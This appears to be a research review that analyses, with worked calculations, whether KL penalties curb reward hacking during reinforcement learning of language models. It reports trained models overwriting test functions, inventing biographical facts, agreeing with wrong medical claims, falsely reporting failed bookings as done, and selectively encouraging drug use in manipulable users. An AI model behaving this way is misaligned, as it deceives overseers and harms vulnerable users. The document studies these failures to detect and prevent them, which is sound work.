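| Score | Before training | Trained without the loophole | Trained with the loophole |
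|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

When trained with the double weight, the model filled its biographies with exact dates, institutions and awards, many of them invented. Correctness fell to half its original value, while training with equal weights more than doubled correctness.

### What the exploit gained and what it cost in KL

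By the time hacking took over in the coding task, the model was solving about 35% of the training problems honestly. A policy that continued at this rate would earn 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average. A policy that always replaced the tests would earn 3.5, so the exploit adds 1.95 points.

If the reference model replaced the tests in 1 response out of 10,000, a model that always replaced them would have a KL divergence of at least ln(10,000) = 9.2 nats from it, and the penalty at β = 0.001 would be 0.009 points. The measured rate of 0.09% gives 7.0 nats and a penalty of 0.007 points. The gain is more than 200 times the penalty in both cases. The penalty would equal the gain at β = 0.21 with the assumed rate and at β = 0.28 with the measured one.

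The biography task shows how little a β of 0.001 restrains a policy. Under the reward with double weight on detail, the hacked biographies score about 0.65 points more than those of the model trained without the loophole. That gain offsets the penalty on about 650 nats, which is more than 1 nat per token even in a biography at the 512-token maximum.

These figures assume that the penalty applies to the total KL of a response. Some trainers average KL over tokens, which can greatly change the result. If a trainer subtracted the average KL per token from the reward, 9.2 nats over a 300-token program would count as 0.03, and β would have to reach about 64 to offset the exploit.

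GRPO normally puts the KL term in the loss instead, and divides both this term and the reward term by the number of tokens, so the balance between them stays roughly as calculated. Wong and colleagues do not specify how they averaged, but they describe a per-token KL loss, and they adapted their trainer from Verl, an open-source library that follows this pattern.

GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so the scale of the reward doesn't matter. When 35% of responses succeed, the standard deviation is 1.4 points. A nominal β of 0.001 is then equivalent to 0.0014 in points of reward, and the nominal β needed to offset the exploit falls modestly, from 0.21 to 0.15. The same division strongly reinforces rare successes. If only 1 response in a group of 16 succeeds, its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average, and that response may have succeeded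 by using the exploit if the model cannot solve the problem.

The true restraint was probably weaker still, because the pull of GRPO's KL expression levels off, as Liu and colleagues showed.

None of these experiments shows what a larger β would have done. *Steering RL Training* does not mention a KL coefficient, and the later paper uses only one value. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collects 325 training runs, most on the same coding task with the same default β of 0.001. Some runs used 0.01, but the paper does not report their results separately. By the calculation above, the penalty at that β would still be only 0.07 points, compared with a gain of 1.95.

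### Why the best policy under the penalty would hack less

A KL penalty also allows a better policy than the two compared so far, one that always hacks and one that solves 35% of the problems. An honest solution earns 3.5 points, the same as an exploit, and at the optimum of the penalized objective, two responses with equal reward keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and hacks it in 0.09%, honest solutions would outnumber exploits by about 220 to 1 at the optimum, whatever the value of β. Always solving this problem requires a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats, compared with 7.0 for always replacing the tests.

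The optimal policy would therefore hack mainly on problems that the reference almost never solves. A set of hard problems may contain many of these, so the formula does predict some hacking. But it does not predict that the model would also replace the tests when its program was correct, which happened in 14% of all responses and earned no extra reward. At the optimum, replacing the tests would have remained as rare among correct solutions as it was before training. *Steering RL Training* also reports that these correct solutions gave way to wrong ones toward the end of some runs, as though the model was unlearning how to solve the problems.

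Deng and colleagues saw a similar departure in a second loophole, where a program earns full reward if it passes the examples shown in the prompt. Before training, most of the wrong programs that passed were ordinary faulty attempts, and programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer. Both kinds earned the same reward, so the optimum would have preserved their ratio, but the hard-coded programs came to dominate during training.

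A likely reason is that the same few lines can replace `run_tests()` on every problem, while each honest solution requires different code. The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, but a neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so an exploit that succeeds on one problem becomes more likely on all the others. Deng and colleagues built this effect into a simulator of training and could identify particular problems where a successful hack most increased hacking on other problems.

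This failure therefore has two causes. First, the network generalized the exploit to problems where using it gained nothing, which is not a property of KL. Second, the penalty was too small to undo this behavior, since β times 7.0 nats is less than a hundredth of a point.

### Base rates and when hacking takes over

A behavior's base rate is a better guide to the KL it requires than to whether, or how soon, it will emerge in training. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each problem to measure how often models hacked before training. They compared this rate with the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the onset than models that had rarely hacked.

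Chance is one reason. With 256 responses per step and a base rate of 0.09%, a hack or attempted hack appears about once every four or five steps, so a few samples early in training can make a large difference. Sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 raises this to about one per step, and Deng and colleagues found that larger groups did make hacking start earlier.

Hacking also depends on how many honest solutions compete with the exploit. When the easiest problems came first, hacking began earlier than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order grouped the hard problems at the end, when few honest solutions remained to compete with the exploit. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, replacing hard problems with easier ones throughout training reduced the share of runs that hacked from 100% to 60% and delayed hacking by about 70 steps on average. The learning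 rate may matter more than the order or difficulty of the problems. At less than half the usual rate, hacking apparently never became dominant before Deng and colleagues' runs ended.

Their simulator learned from ten runs of a smaller model and then predicted the median onset for eight training setups with an average error of 11%. They used it to choose four orders of problems, which delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. Since all these orders use the same starting model and problems, a KL budget would allow the same exploit in each of them, and the details of training determine which of the allowed policies the model reaches.

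Base rates still matter when other conditions stay the same. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied an arithmetic game in which a model is supposed to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and it can hack the game by changing the target or rewriting the test. When they trained eight open models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack.

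Before reinforcement learning, they then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of the examples contained a hack, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it could not find a solution. The fine-tuned models rarely hacked at first, but most of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to do so during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking in 96% of its responses, while Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

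Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the share of hacks mattered by fine-tuning three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models began hacking latest when the share was 5%. This fits the expectation that a higher base rate leads hacking to begin earlier, though the SimHack evidence shows that other parts of the training setup can outweigh this effect.

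Fine-tuning also affected which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, as in its fine-tuning examples, whereas a smaller model that had learned to hack without such examples changed the target to a number it could reach. If a developer uses the fine-tuned model as the reference, a few bad examples both give reinforcement learning something to amplify and reduce the KL penalty for amplifying it. If the reference hacks 1.2% of the time, the rate in its examples, a model can always hack with a KL divergence of only 4.4 nats from it.

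### Praise, agreement and goblins

The reference model rarely replaces a test suite, so a policy that always does so needs a KL divergence of several nats. Many harmful conversational habits are already common in the reference model, and a policy can make them universal with much less KL.

If a chatbot's reference model opens 5% of its answers with praise for the user, doing so every time requires a KL divergence of 3.0 nats, or 0.01 nats per token for answers of 300 tokens. If the reference agrees with 30% of the wrong claims that users make, agreeing with all of them requires 1.2 nats, or 0.004 per token. Most people would consider the second change far worse, since a patient can ignore a compliment more easily than a false diagnosis. But it requires less than half as much KL, because the reference already agrees with wrong claims more often than it opens with praise.

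Agreement can also come with praise. If the two are independent in the reference model, a policy that always does both needs a KL divergence of 4.2 nats. If the reference model praises users only when it is about to agree with them, 3.0 nats is enough for both. A reward for warmth could then produce agreement without adding to the KL divergence that the praise already requires.

A partial change requires even less KL divergence. If the reference agrees with 30% of wrong claims and the policy agrees with 53%, the same gap of 23 percentage points as between the two medical models, the minimum KL is only 0.11 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is about a ten-thousandth of a point of reward.

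In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company did not publish the update's KL divergence from any reference model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change was small by this measure.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a conspicuous but much less serious change. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward tended to favor answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

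The account gives no KL figures, but an example shows how differently such changes rank by KL. Suppose a reference model mentions goblins in 1 answer out of 10,000. The table compares the KL divergence needed to make this and the other behaviors certain.

| Behavior | Base rate | KL to make it certain | Penalty at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a goblin | 0.01% (assumed) | 9.2 nats | 0.009 |
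| Replacing the tests | 0.09% (measured) | 7.0 nats | 0.007 |
| Opening with praise | 5% (assumed) | 3.0 nats | 0.003 |
| Agreeing with a wrong claim | 30% (assumed) | 1.2 nats | 0.001 |

Putting a goblin in every answer would require nearly eight times as much KL divergence as agreeing with every false claim. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the goblins could still let the model agree with whatever its users believed.

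The actual rise was far smaller than this. With the same assumed base rate, a 175% increase requires about 0.0001 nats per answer on average, which would be too small to distinguish from noise in a KL estimate. OpenAI noticed the habit through user complaints and staff reports. It found the cause by comparing answers with and without the creatures and checking which reward gave higher scores to the answers that had them.

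Mentions of goblins also spread in a way that a KL penalty measured from a recent reference model would not limit. They rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI applied the reward only with those instructions. OpenAI then reused model outputs as fine-tuning data, and the data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins. If a developer uses a model fine-tuned on such data as the new reference, the penalty measures departures from a model that already mentions goblins often, and it can even help preserve the habit.

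### Whether β was simply too low

For the coding task, it is reasonable to object that we can learn little about KL from these runs, because a coefficient of 0.001 penalizes almost nothing. A β of 0.28 in points of reward would make a policy that always hacks no better than one that solves 35% of the problems. On a problem the model cannot solve, the exploit gains 3 points, and offsetting that would take a β of about 0.43. Even the open-instruct library's default of 0.05 would be far too low with this reward.

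In principle, such a high β would do little harm to honest learning. If the reference solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.4 would still solve it in more than 99%, because the 3 extra points easily outweigh the penalty on 1.6 nats. A strict KL budget could also limit hacking while leaving room for honest learning. The total KL would have to stay under 0.38 nats to keep hacks below 10% of responses, while raising the success rate from 20% to 35% requires at least 0.06 nats.

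Real training will probably produce more KL than these minimums, which assume a policy that writes exactly as the reference does except that it succeeds more often. A model that learns to program better also changes its variable names, comments and preferred methods, and each of these changes adds KL. Raising the success rate from 20% to 35% increases the reward by 0.45 points. At β = 0.2, the penalty cancels this gain once the total KL reaches 2.3 nats. At β = 0.4, it does so at 1.1 nats, which is less than 0.004 nats per token in a 300-token program.

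Neither Wong and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues report how much KL their honest runs used, so we can't tell from their work whether a suitable β exists. The results of Cohen and colleagues and of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* are discouraging, because in both, a penalty heavy enough to stop the exploit also prevented most useful learning.

Raising β helps much less on the medical task. We assume that, on questions where the patient is wrong, the reference model answers 25% correctly, agrees with the patient on 30%, and makes some other mistake on 45%. We also assume that training cannot improve the model's medical knowledge, so the 25% stays fixed. Agreement earns 0.5 points more than another mistake, so the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of agreement to other mistakes by exp(0.5/β). With β = 0.4, which would roughly offset the coding exploit, agreement still rises from 30% to 52%.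 With β = 0.2, it rises to 67%.

Holding agreement to 35% would take a β of about 1.8, which would also prevent most of the learning the developer wanted. At that β, even a policy with perfect medical knowledge would answer only 34% of these questions correctly, up from 25% before training. The penalty per nat would be so large that the extra point for a correct answer would have little effect.

The two tasks differ because the reference model rarely replaces the tests but often agrees with users. A larger β can make the penalty for a rare exploit exceed its reward while still allowing solutions that the reference produces fairly often. It cannot do the same for sycophancy, because KL measures only departure from the reference, and at a base rate of 30%, agreeing with the patient is no greater a departure than answering correctly.

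Changing the reference would help more than changing the coefficient. If the reference agreed with wrong claims only 1% of the time and was still right on 25% of the questions, the same β of 0.4 would limit agreement to about 3%. Khalifa and colleagues tried something similar in their arithmetic game by removing the hacked examples from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B and repeating the reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tested. They do not give a KL coefficient, and removing the examples changed the starting model as well as any reference based on it, so the improvement may not have come from a KL penalty at all.

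## Manipulation of a small minority of users, and other rare behavior

In the coding and medical tasks, the unwanted behavior spread to a large share of the model's responses. A behavior that reaches only a few users, or appears once in many thousands of responses, adds much less to the average KL divergence, however much harm it does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot that learned to encourage drug use, theft and other harmful behavior in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so, while giving everyone else ordinary, sensible advice.

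### A chatbot trained on user ratings

User ratings, such as a thumbs up, are an attractive reward because companies can collect them for free. Williams and colleagues studied how training on such ratings might affect a chatbot, using language models to simulate the users. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. It acted as a therapist, tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised people who were considering something harmful for the first time, or answered political questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 130,000 opening situations for these conversations.

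A second model read each reply and predicted how the user would rate it, from 1 to 10. In every round, the 1/16 of conversations with the highest predicted ratings counted as thumbs up, and the 1/16 with the lowest counted as thumbs down. KTO, an algorithm that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad, then updated the chatbot, and the next round began with new conversations.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging users' addictions and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had gone through. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by splitting the users into two groups. "Gameable" users wanted the chatbot to approve of a harmful plan, such as overspending, and rated it accordingly. The others wanted it to talk them out of the plan. The chatbot also saw notes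 that described gameable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage them and to treat the others properly. The gameable users fared about as badly as they did when there were many more of them. In one transcript, a chatbot trained on both groups tells a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days that he needs a small hit to keep his job. When the notes describe the same man as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot tries to steer him away from the drug.

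The chatbot also learned to target gameable users when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a version with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, and the chatbot learned even faster to encourage harm in people who liked red. When the notes and opening messages were the same for both groups, the chatbot had to tell them apart by the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

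Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, because the chatbot scored the same after training with 2% gameable users as it had before. Adding safety examples hardly helped, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, though these are small, old models by 2026 standards. The users were simulated, so the experiment does not measure how many real people would reward such replies.

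The published training settings include a β of 0.1 for KTO, which controls how strongly the algorithm holds the policy to a reference model. They don't include a separate KL penalty. The figures in nats below are therefore calculations, not measurements from these runs.

### Why an average over users hides the change

Suppose that manipulating a gameable user requires a KL divergence of 5 nats, which is enough for the policy to always give a kind of reply that the reference model gives once in 148 conversations. If 2% of users are gameable and the policy doesn't change for the rest, the average KL is 0.1 nats. A developer who saw this average might assume that the chatbot had changed slightly for every user. If the KL really were 0.1 nats for each user, the probability of any behavior could not have shifted by more than 22 percentage points.

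KL compares two policies' responses to the same prompt. The notes about the user are part of that prompt, so distinguishing between users does not itself increase the KL. A policy's misbehavior can therefore depend on any cue in the prompt.

Averaging over users affects a KL penalty and a KL budget differently. With a fixed β, a smaller share of gameable users reduces both the average reward gained by manipulating them and the average penalty for doing so by the same factor. The optimal policy toward a gameable user is therefore the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it, which fits what Williams and colleagues observed. A budget for the average KL protects a minority less, because the policy can use the whole budget on them. An average of 0.1 nats allows 5 nats for each user in a 2% minority and 20 nats for each user in a 0.5% minority.

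A small minority of users can supply many training examples. The forum version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris doesn't make up 5% of its training data. If a company trained on 10 million rated conversations, 0.01% of them would be 1,000 examples. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose by 5 nats on those conversations and stayed the same on the rest, the average KL would rise by only 0.0005 nats.

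### Rare responses at the scale of a billion users

A behavior can also be rare within one kind of conversation, with no cue that separates the affected users from the rest. If training raises its probability from p to a much larger but still small q, the event-probability bound gives a minimum KL of about q · (ln(q/p) − 1), which is tiny because q is small, even if the logarithm is large.

The table starts from a base rate of one in a billion. It assumes a billion users who each have one conversation of this kind per day.

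| Rate after training | Minimum KL | Harmful conversations per day | Expected number in 100,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (no change) | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0000004 nats | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00008 nats | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 1 million | 100 |

Making the behavior certain would require a KL divergence of 20.7 nats, but 0.013 nats is enough to produce a million harmful conversations a day. At β = 0.001, the penalty for 0.013 nats is about a hundred-thousandth of a point of reward. If only one conversation in a hundred were of this kind, the average KL and the number of harmful conversations would both be a hundred times smaller, so the number of harmful conversations per nat would stay the same.

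A policy can also get a high proxy reward at a low KL when reward errors are heavy-tailed, because it can gain from extreme errors that it produces very rarely. However, the two open reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* appeared to be light-tailed, so this may not be a common problem in practice.

### Whether training can raise what it never samples

Even if a KL budget allows these changes, reinforcement learning may not produce them, because it seldom reinforces a response that the policy never produces. Wong and colleagues' coding runs sampled 51,200 responses in 200 steps. A behavior with a base rate of one in a billion would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing even once, so training of that size would almost never make it more common by rewarding it directly.

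The objection applies to rare responses but not to rare users, because Williams and colleagues simulated thousands of conversations per round, and a 2% minority would supply dozens of them. Harmful replies were also uncommon before training, when the chatbot behaved well in almost every setting, but they were evidently common enough that they or similar ones came up during training.

A further experiment suggests that training can make a behavior more common without reinforcing clear examples of it, provided that milder versions appear and earn more reward. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful before each update. In the therapy setting, it caught most of the seriously harmful ones, so the chatbot trained mainly on acceptable or borderline replies. The chatbot still learned to give extremely harmful advice, and eventually GPT-4o-mini was rejecting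 nearly all of its conversations. Williams and colleagues think the chatbot extrapolated from small differences, because slightly harmful replies had received better ratings than harmless ones.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested the objection more directly. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three of the same settings, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. They used GRPO, the algorithm from the coding runs, instead of KTO. In Williams and colleagues' setup, KTO selected the best 10 of 160 replies to different prompts. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that KTO easily picks up a rare harmful reply this way, while GRPO mostly reinforces what a model already does consistently.

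Their therapy results support this view. In that setting, larger chat models learned less targeted harm, while two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned about as much as the smallest chat models. Safety training seems to have made the harmful replies too rare to reinforce. But in the advice and political settings, larger models learned more targeted harm. The therapist role partly explains the difference, since adding it to the advice setting removed the link between size and harm.

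The GRPO runs were also short, at 3,000 responses each. If a model gave harmful replies to 1% of gameable users, a run would include about 15 such replies. GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes, so a longer run might have overcome the protection that the larger models showed in the therapy setting.

A model's behavior before training poorly predicted what it learned. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, initially treated both groups of users alike, but the 4-billion-parameter model later became more harmful than models half its size or less. Eshuijs and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to harmful replies, which determines the KL divergence needed to make those replies certain. Within a model family, larger models assigned them lower probabilities, but this did not explain why larger models became safer in one setting and more harmful in the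 others.

Training on real users' feedback weakens the objection further, because a chatbot with a billion conversations a day would produce even a one-in-a-billion reply about once a day. Users can also ask for an output that the model would rarely produce unprompted and then reward it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that people who can only rate a model's outputs can use a small amount of malicious feedback to make it spread false information.

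### What a sample of 100,000 responses reveals

Suppose training has raised the frequency of a behavior from one in a billion responses to one in 100,000, and the developer estimates the KL from 100,000 responses. The expected number of cases is one, but there is a 37% chance of none. In a more typical sample of 1,000 responses, the chance of none is 99%. When the behavior is missing from the sample, its increase slightly lowers the KL estimate, because every other response has become a little less probable.

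The behavior won't be noticeable in the estimated KL even if the sample includes it. One case with a log ratio of 9.2 nats adds only 0.00009 nats to the average over 100,000 responses. The policy will usually have changed in many other ways too. If these changes give the log ratio a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average has a standard error of about 0.0095 nats, a hundred times the amount that the one case adds.

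Amini and colleagues' steadier estimator can reflect a rare behavior even when no sampled response contains it, if the behavior begins with an unusual token at a point that ordinary responses also reach. But the estimator still outputs a single total, so the behavior's contribution of 0.00008 nats would be impossible to distinguish from the effects of the policy's other changes.

Reading the responses detects rare harmful behavior better than estimating the KL does. If one response in 1,000 were harmful, the sample would contain about 100 harmful responses. A competent classifier could find them, but their contribution to the KL would still be close to the standard error. For the targeted chatbot, a few hundred test conversations with gameable users would have been enough to reveal the manipulation. The benchmarks missed it because their prompts lacked the cues that triggered it.

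### Limiting the worst prompt instead of the average

A developer can report or limit the largest KL over prompts instead of the average. In the example above, averaging hid the large KL for each affected user. Using the maximum raises the figure from 0.1 to 5 nats and makes the change for gameable users obvious, as long as the test prompts include some of them.

The maximum KL across prompts is harder to measure than the average. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses to each and the same standard deviation of 3 nats, the estimate for a single prompt has a standard error of about 0.95 nats. The largest of the 1,000 estimates would then be about 3 nats too high even if the true KL were the same for every prompt. A strict limit can also block useful learning. For example, a limit of 5 nats per prompt would prevent a model from learning to always solve a math problem that the reference solves once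 in 1,000 attempts, because that requires 6.9 nats.

The test set may also be too small to contain the worst prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues addressed this problem for harmful behavior, though not for KL, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measured the probability of a harmful answer to each of several hundred queries, mostly requests for help with dangerous chemicals or biological substances. They transformed these probabilities with two logarithms, fitted a straight line to the ten highest, and extended it to predict the probability for the worst query in a set of up to 90,000.

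The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. Both methods assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the test set.

Measuring or forecasting the maximum KL across prompts would not reveal a behavior that is equally rare on every prompt. If the KL is 0.00008 nats on each prompt, the maximum is also 0.00008 nats.

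### Capping the probability ratio

One can limit rare behavior directly by requiring that no response become more than c times as probable as under the reference:

π(y|x) ≤ c · π_ref(y|x) for every response y

For every prompt, the probability of any event is at most c times its base rate, which follows from adding up the probabilities of the responses in which the event occurs.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, presented at a workshop in 2016, follow this rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes how they work. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a reference distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from, for example, the top 10%. The top 10% now has all the probability, so each action in it is ten times as likely as before. The expected harm from any side effect is therefore at most ten times what it would be under the reference.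 Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

A ratio cap and a KL budget can allow the same total KL but very different increases in rare events. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% has a cap of 100 and a KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most one in 10 million, or 100 cases a day in the example above. A KL budget of 4.6 nats allows the same event to reach about 25% of responses. A limit on chi-squared divergence allows an increase between these two.

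A quantilizer is simple to build for a language model. Drawing 100 responses from the reference model, ranking them by reward and picking one of the best 10 at random guarantees that no response becomes more than 10 times as probable as it was under the reference. It also requires 100 times as much computation per answer. Limiting the ratio at each token would require less computation but give a much weaker guarantee, because a cap of 1.1 per token allows a 200-token response to become 190 million times as probable.

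The main drawback is lost performance. If the reference solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, a policy with a cap of 100 can solve it in at most 10%. The cap also applies to harmless changes in wording. A policy with a total KL of 10 nats typically makes its own responses about 22,000 times as probable as before, so a cap of 100 would rule it out even if most of the change were in style. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, concludes that the method works best when fairly common actions are much better than the average one. Otherwise, it recommends imitating the reference in most cases.

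The cap also doesn't help when the unwanted behavior is already common. If the reference agrees with 30% of users' wrong claims, a cap of 4 allows the policy to agree with all of them. Taylor also found that quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Developers can also try to measure the rare behavior itself, before and after training. Plain sampling needs about a billion responses to find one case of a one-in-a-billion behavior. Importance sampling needs far fewer. It draws responses from an altered model g that misbehaves often, and then corrects for the alteration:

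Probability of event E = E_{y∼g} [ 1_E(y) · π(y|x) / g(y|x) ]

Here 1_E(y) is 1 if the event occurs in the response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model produces the behavior half the time, and each such response is 500 million times as probable as under the original model. Each of these responses then has a weight of two billionths, and the average is one billionth.

Early work instead searched for unusual inputs that trigger the rare output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared several methods on very small models, and those that searched for such inputs had the lowest average errors. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, these searches often find no trigger and give an estimate of zero.

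Newer methods keep the prompt fixed and alter the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's internal activations to make it less safe. With 500 samples, this method can estimate the probability of a kind of response that occurs around once in 10,000 ordinary samples. 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of containing such a response.

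Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by changing the model's weights. They trained the altered model to produce the event more often, but penalized it for moving too far from the original. Without that limit, the ratios between the two models' probabilities can vary widely, which makes the correction for sampling from the altered model unreliable. For particular tokens that appeared at rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

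That precision would be enough to distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in 100,000, though Yang and colleagues tested only models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. An estimate can also be far too low if the altered model misses some of the ways the behavior occurs. These methods also require someone to define the behavior first, so they can't find a change that nobody thought to look for.

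## Insulin, traffic and pandemic control, where small changes in action add up

A change that is small at every step can add up to serious harm over time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a controller to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. The controller became more likely to give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would. Its action probabilities stayed close to the reference policy's, but its patients' glucose typically moved far outside the healthy range.

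A simplified calculation shows how small changes in insulin dose can add up. Suppose the reference draws each dose independently from a normal distribution, and the trained policy lowers the average dose by 14% of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is half the square of that shift, or about 0.01 nats per dose, and hardly any single dose would look unusual. Over 1,000 doses, the total falls by 140 times the standard deviation of one dose. The standard deviation of the reference's total is only about 32 times that of one dose, so the reference would give so little insulin in about 1 of 200,000 such periods.

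### Comparing actions and comparing visited states

An action-distribution divergence compares what two policies would do in the same state. It measures the divergence between their action probabilities in each state that the trained policy reaches, and averages the results over time:

(1 − γ) · E_π [ Σ_t γ^t · D( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) ]

Here s_t is the state at step t, and D is a divergence such as KL. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, the value in the insulin experiment, a step that comes 100 steps after the first has 37% of the first step's weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average over the steps.

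An occupancy-measure divergence compares where the policies spend their time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in state s taking action a:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π [ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ]

If patients have dangerously high glucose 5% of the time under the reference and 60% of the time under the trained policy, the occupancy measures are far apart, no matter how similar the doses are. A state-only occupancy measure leaves out the action.

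The chi-squared divergence between two occupancy measures is the average of their ratio, minus 1, over the states and actions that the trained policy visits:

χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) = E_{μ_π} [ μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) − 1 ]

A state that the trained policy visits 4 times as often as the reference does adds 3 to this average, weighted by how often the trained policy visits it. In a KL divergence, with the same weighting, it would add ln 4, or about 1.4. A state visited 1,000 times as often would add 999 to this average and 6.9 to a KL divergence.

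### A definition of reward hacking and a bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking to exclude rewards unrelated to the designer's goal, which would not count as proxies. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

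Their traffic simulation fits this definition. The policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers near a highway on-ramp. The true reward favors short commutes. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained on speed alone learned to stop a car on the on-ramp forever. Cars on the highway kept moving fast because nobody merged, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrived.

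Reward models trained on human preferences can also meet the definition. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference's behavior is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, then its correlation r with the true reward is at least 0.9. The definition sets no condition on the proxy in states that the reference never visits, and optimization tends to lead to those states.

Let J(π, R) be the average true reward of a policy and J(π, R̃) its average proxy reward. Let σ_R and σ_R̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. The main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

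[ J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R) ] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · ( [ J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃) ] / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) ) )

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference, in standard deviations. The first term in the large parentheses is the gain in proxy reward, which the designer can measure. The square root is the most that the proxy's errors could contribute to this gain. It grows as the policy visits less familiar states, and it is zero when r = 1.

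Suppose r = 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1. Errors can then account for at most 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy gain. If the proxy rose by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations.

The proof subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy, with both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The remainder is the proxy's error, which has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one distribution to another can change the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and the chi-squared divergence.

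The theorem suggests training on the proxy reward minus λ·√χ², with λ = σ_R̃·√(1 − r²). The bound is zero at the reference policy, so a policy that maximizes it cannot do worse than the reference. But it may do no better, and Laidlaw and colleagues constructed environments where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward while the bound never rises above zero. The theorem also does not apply to policies that visit any state the reference never visits.

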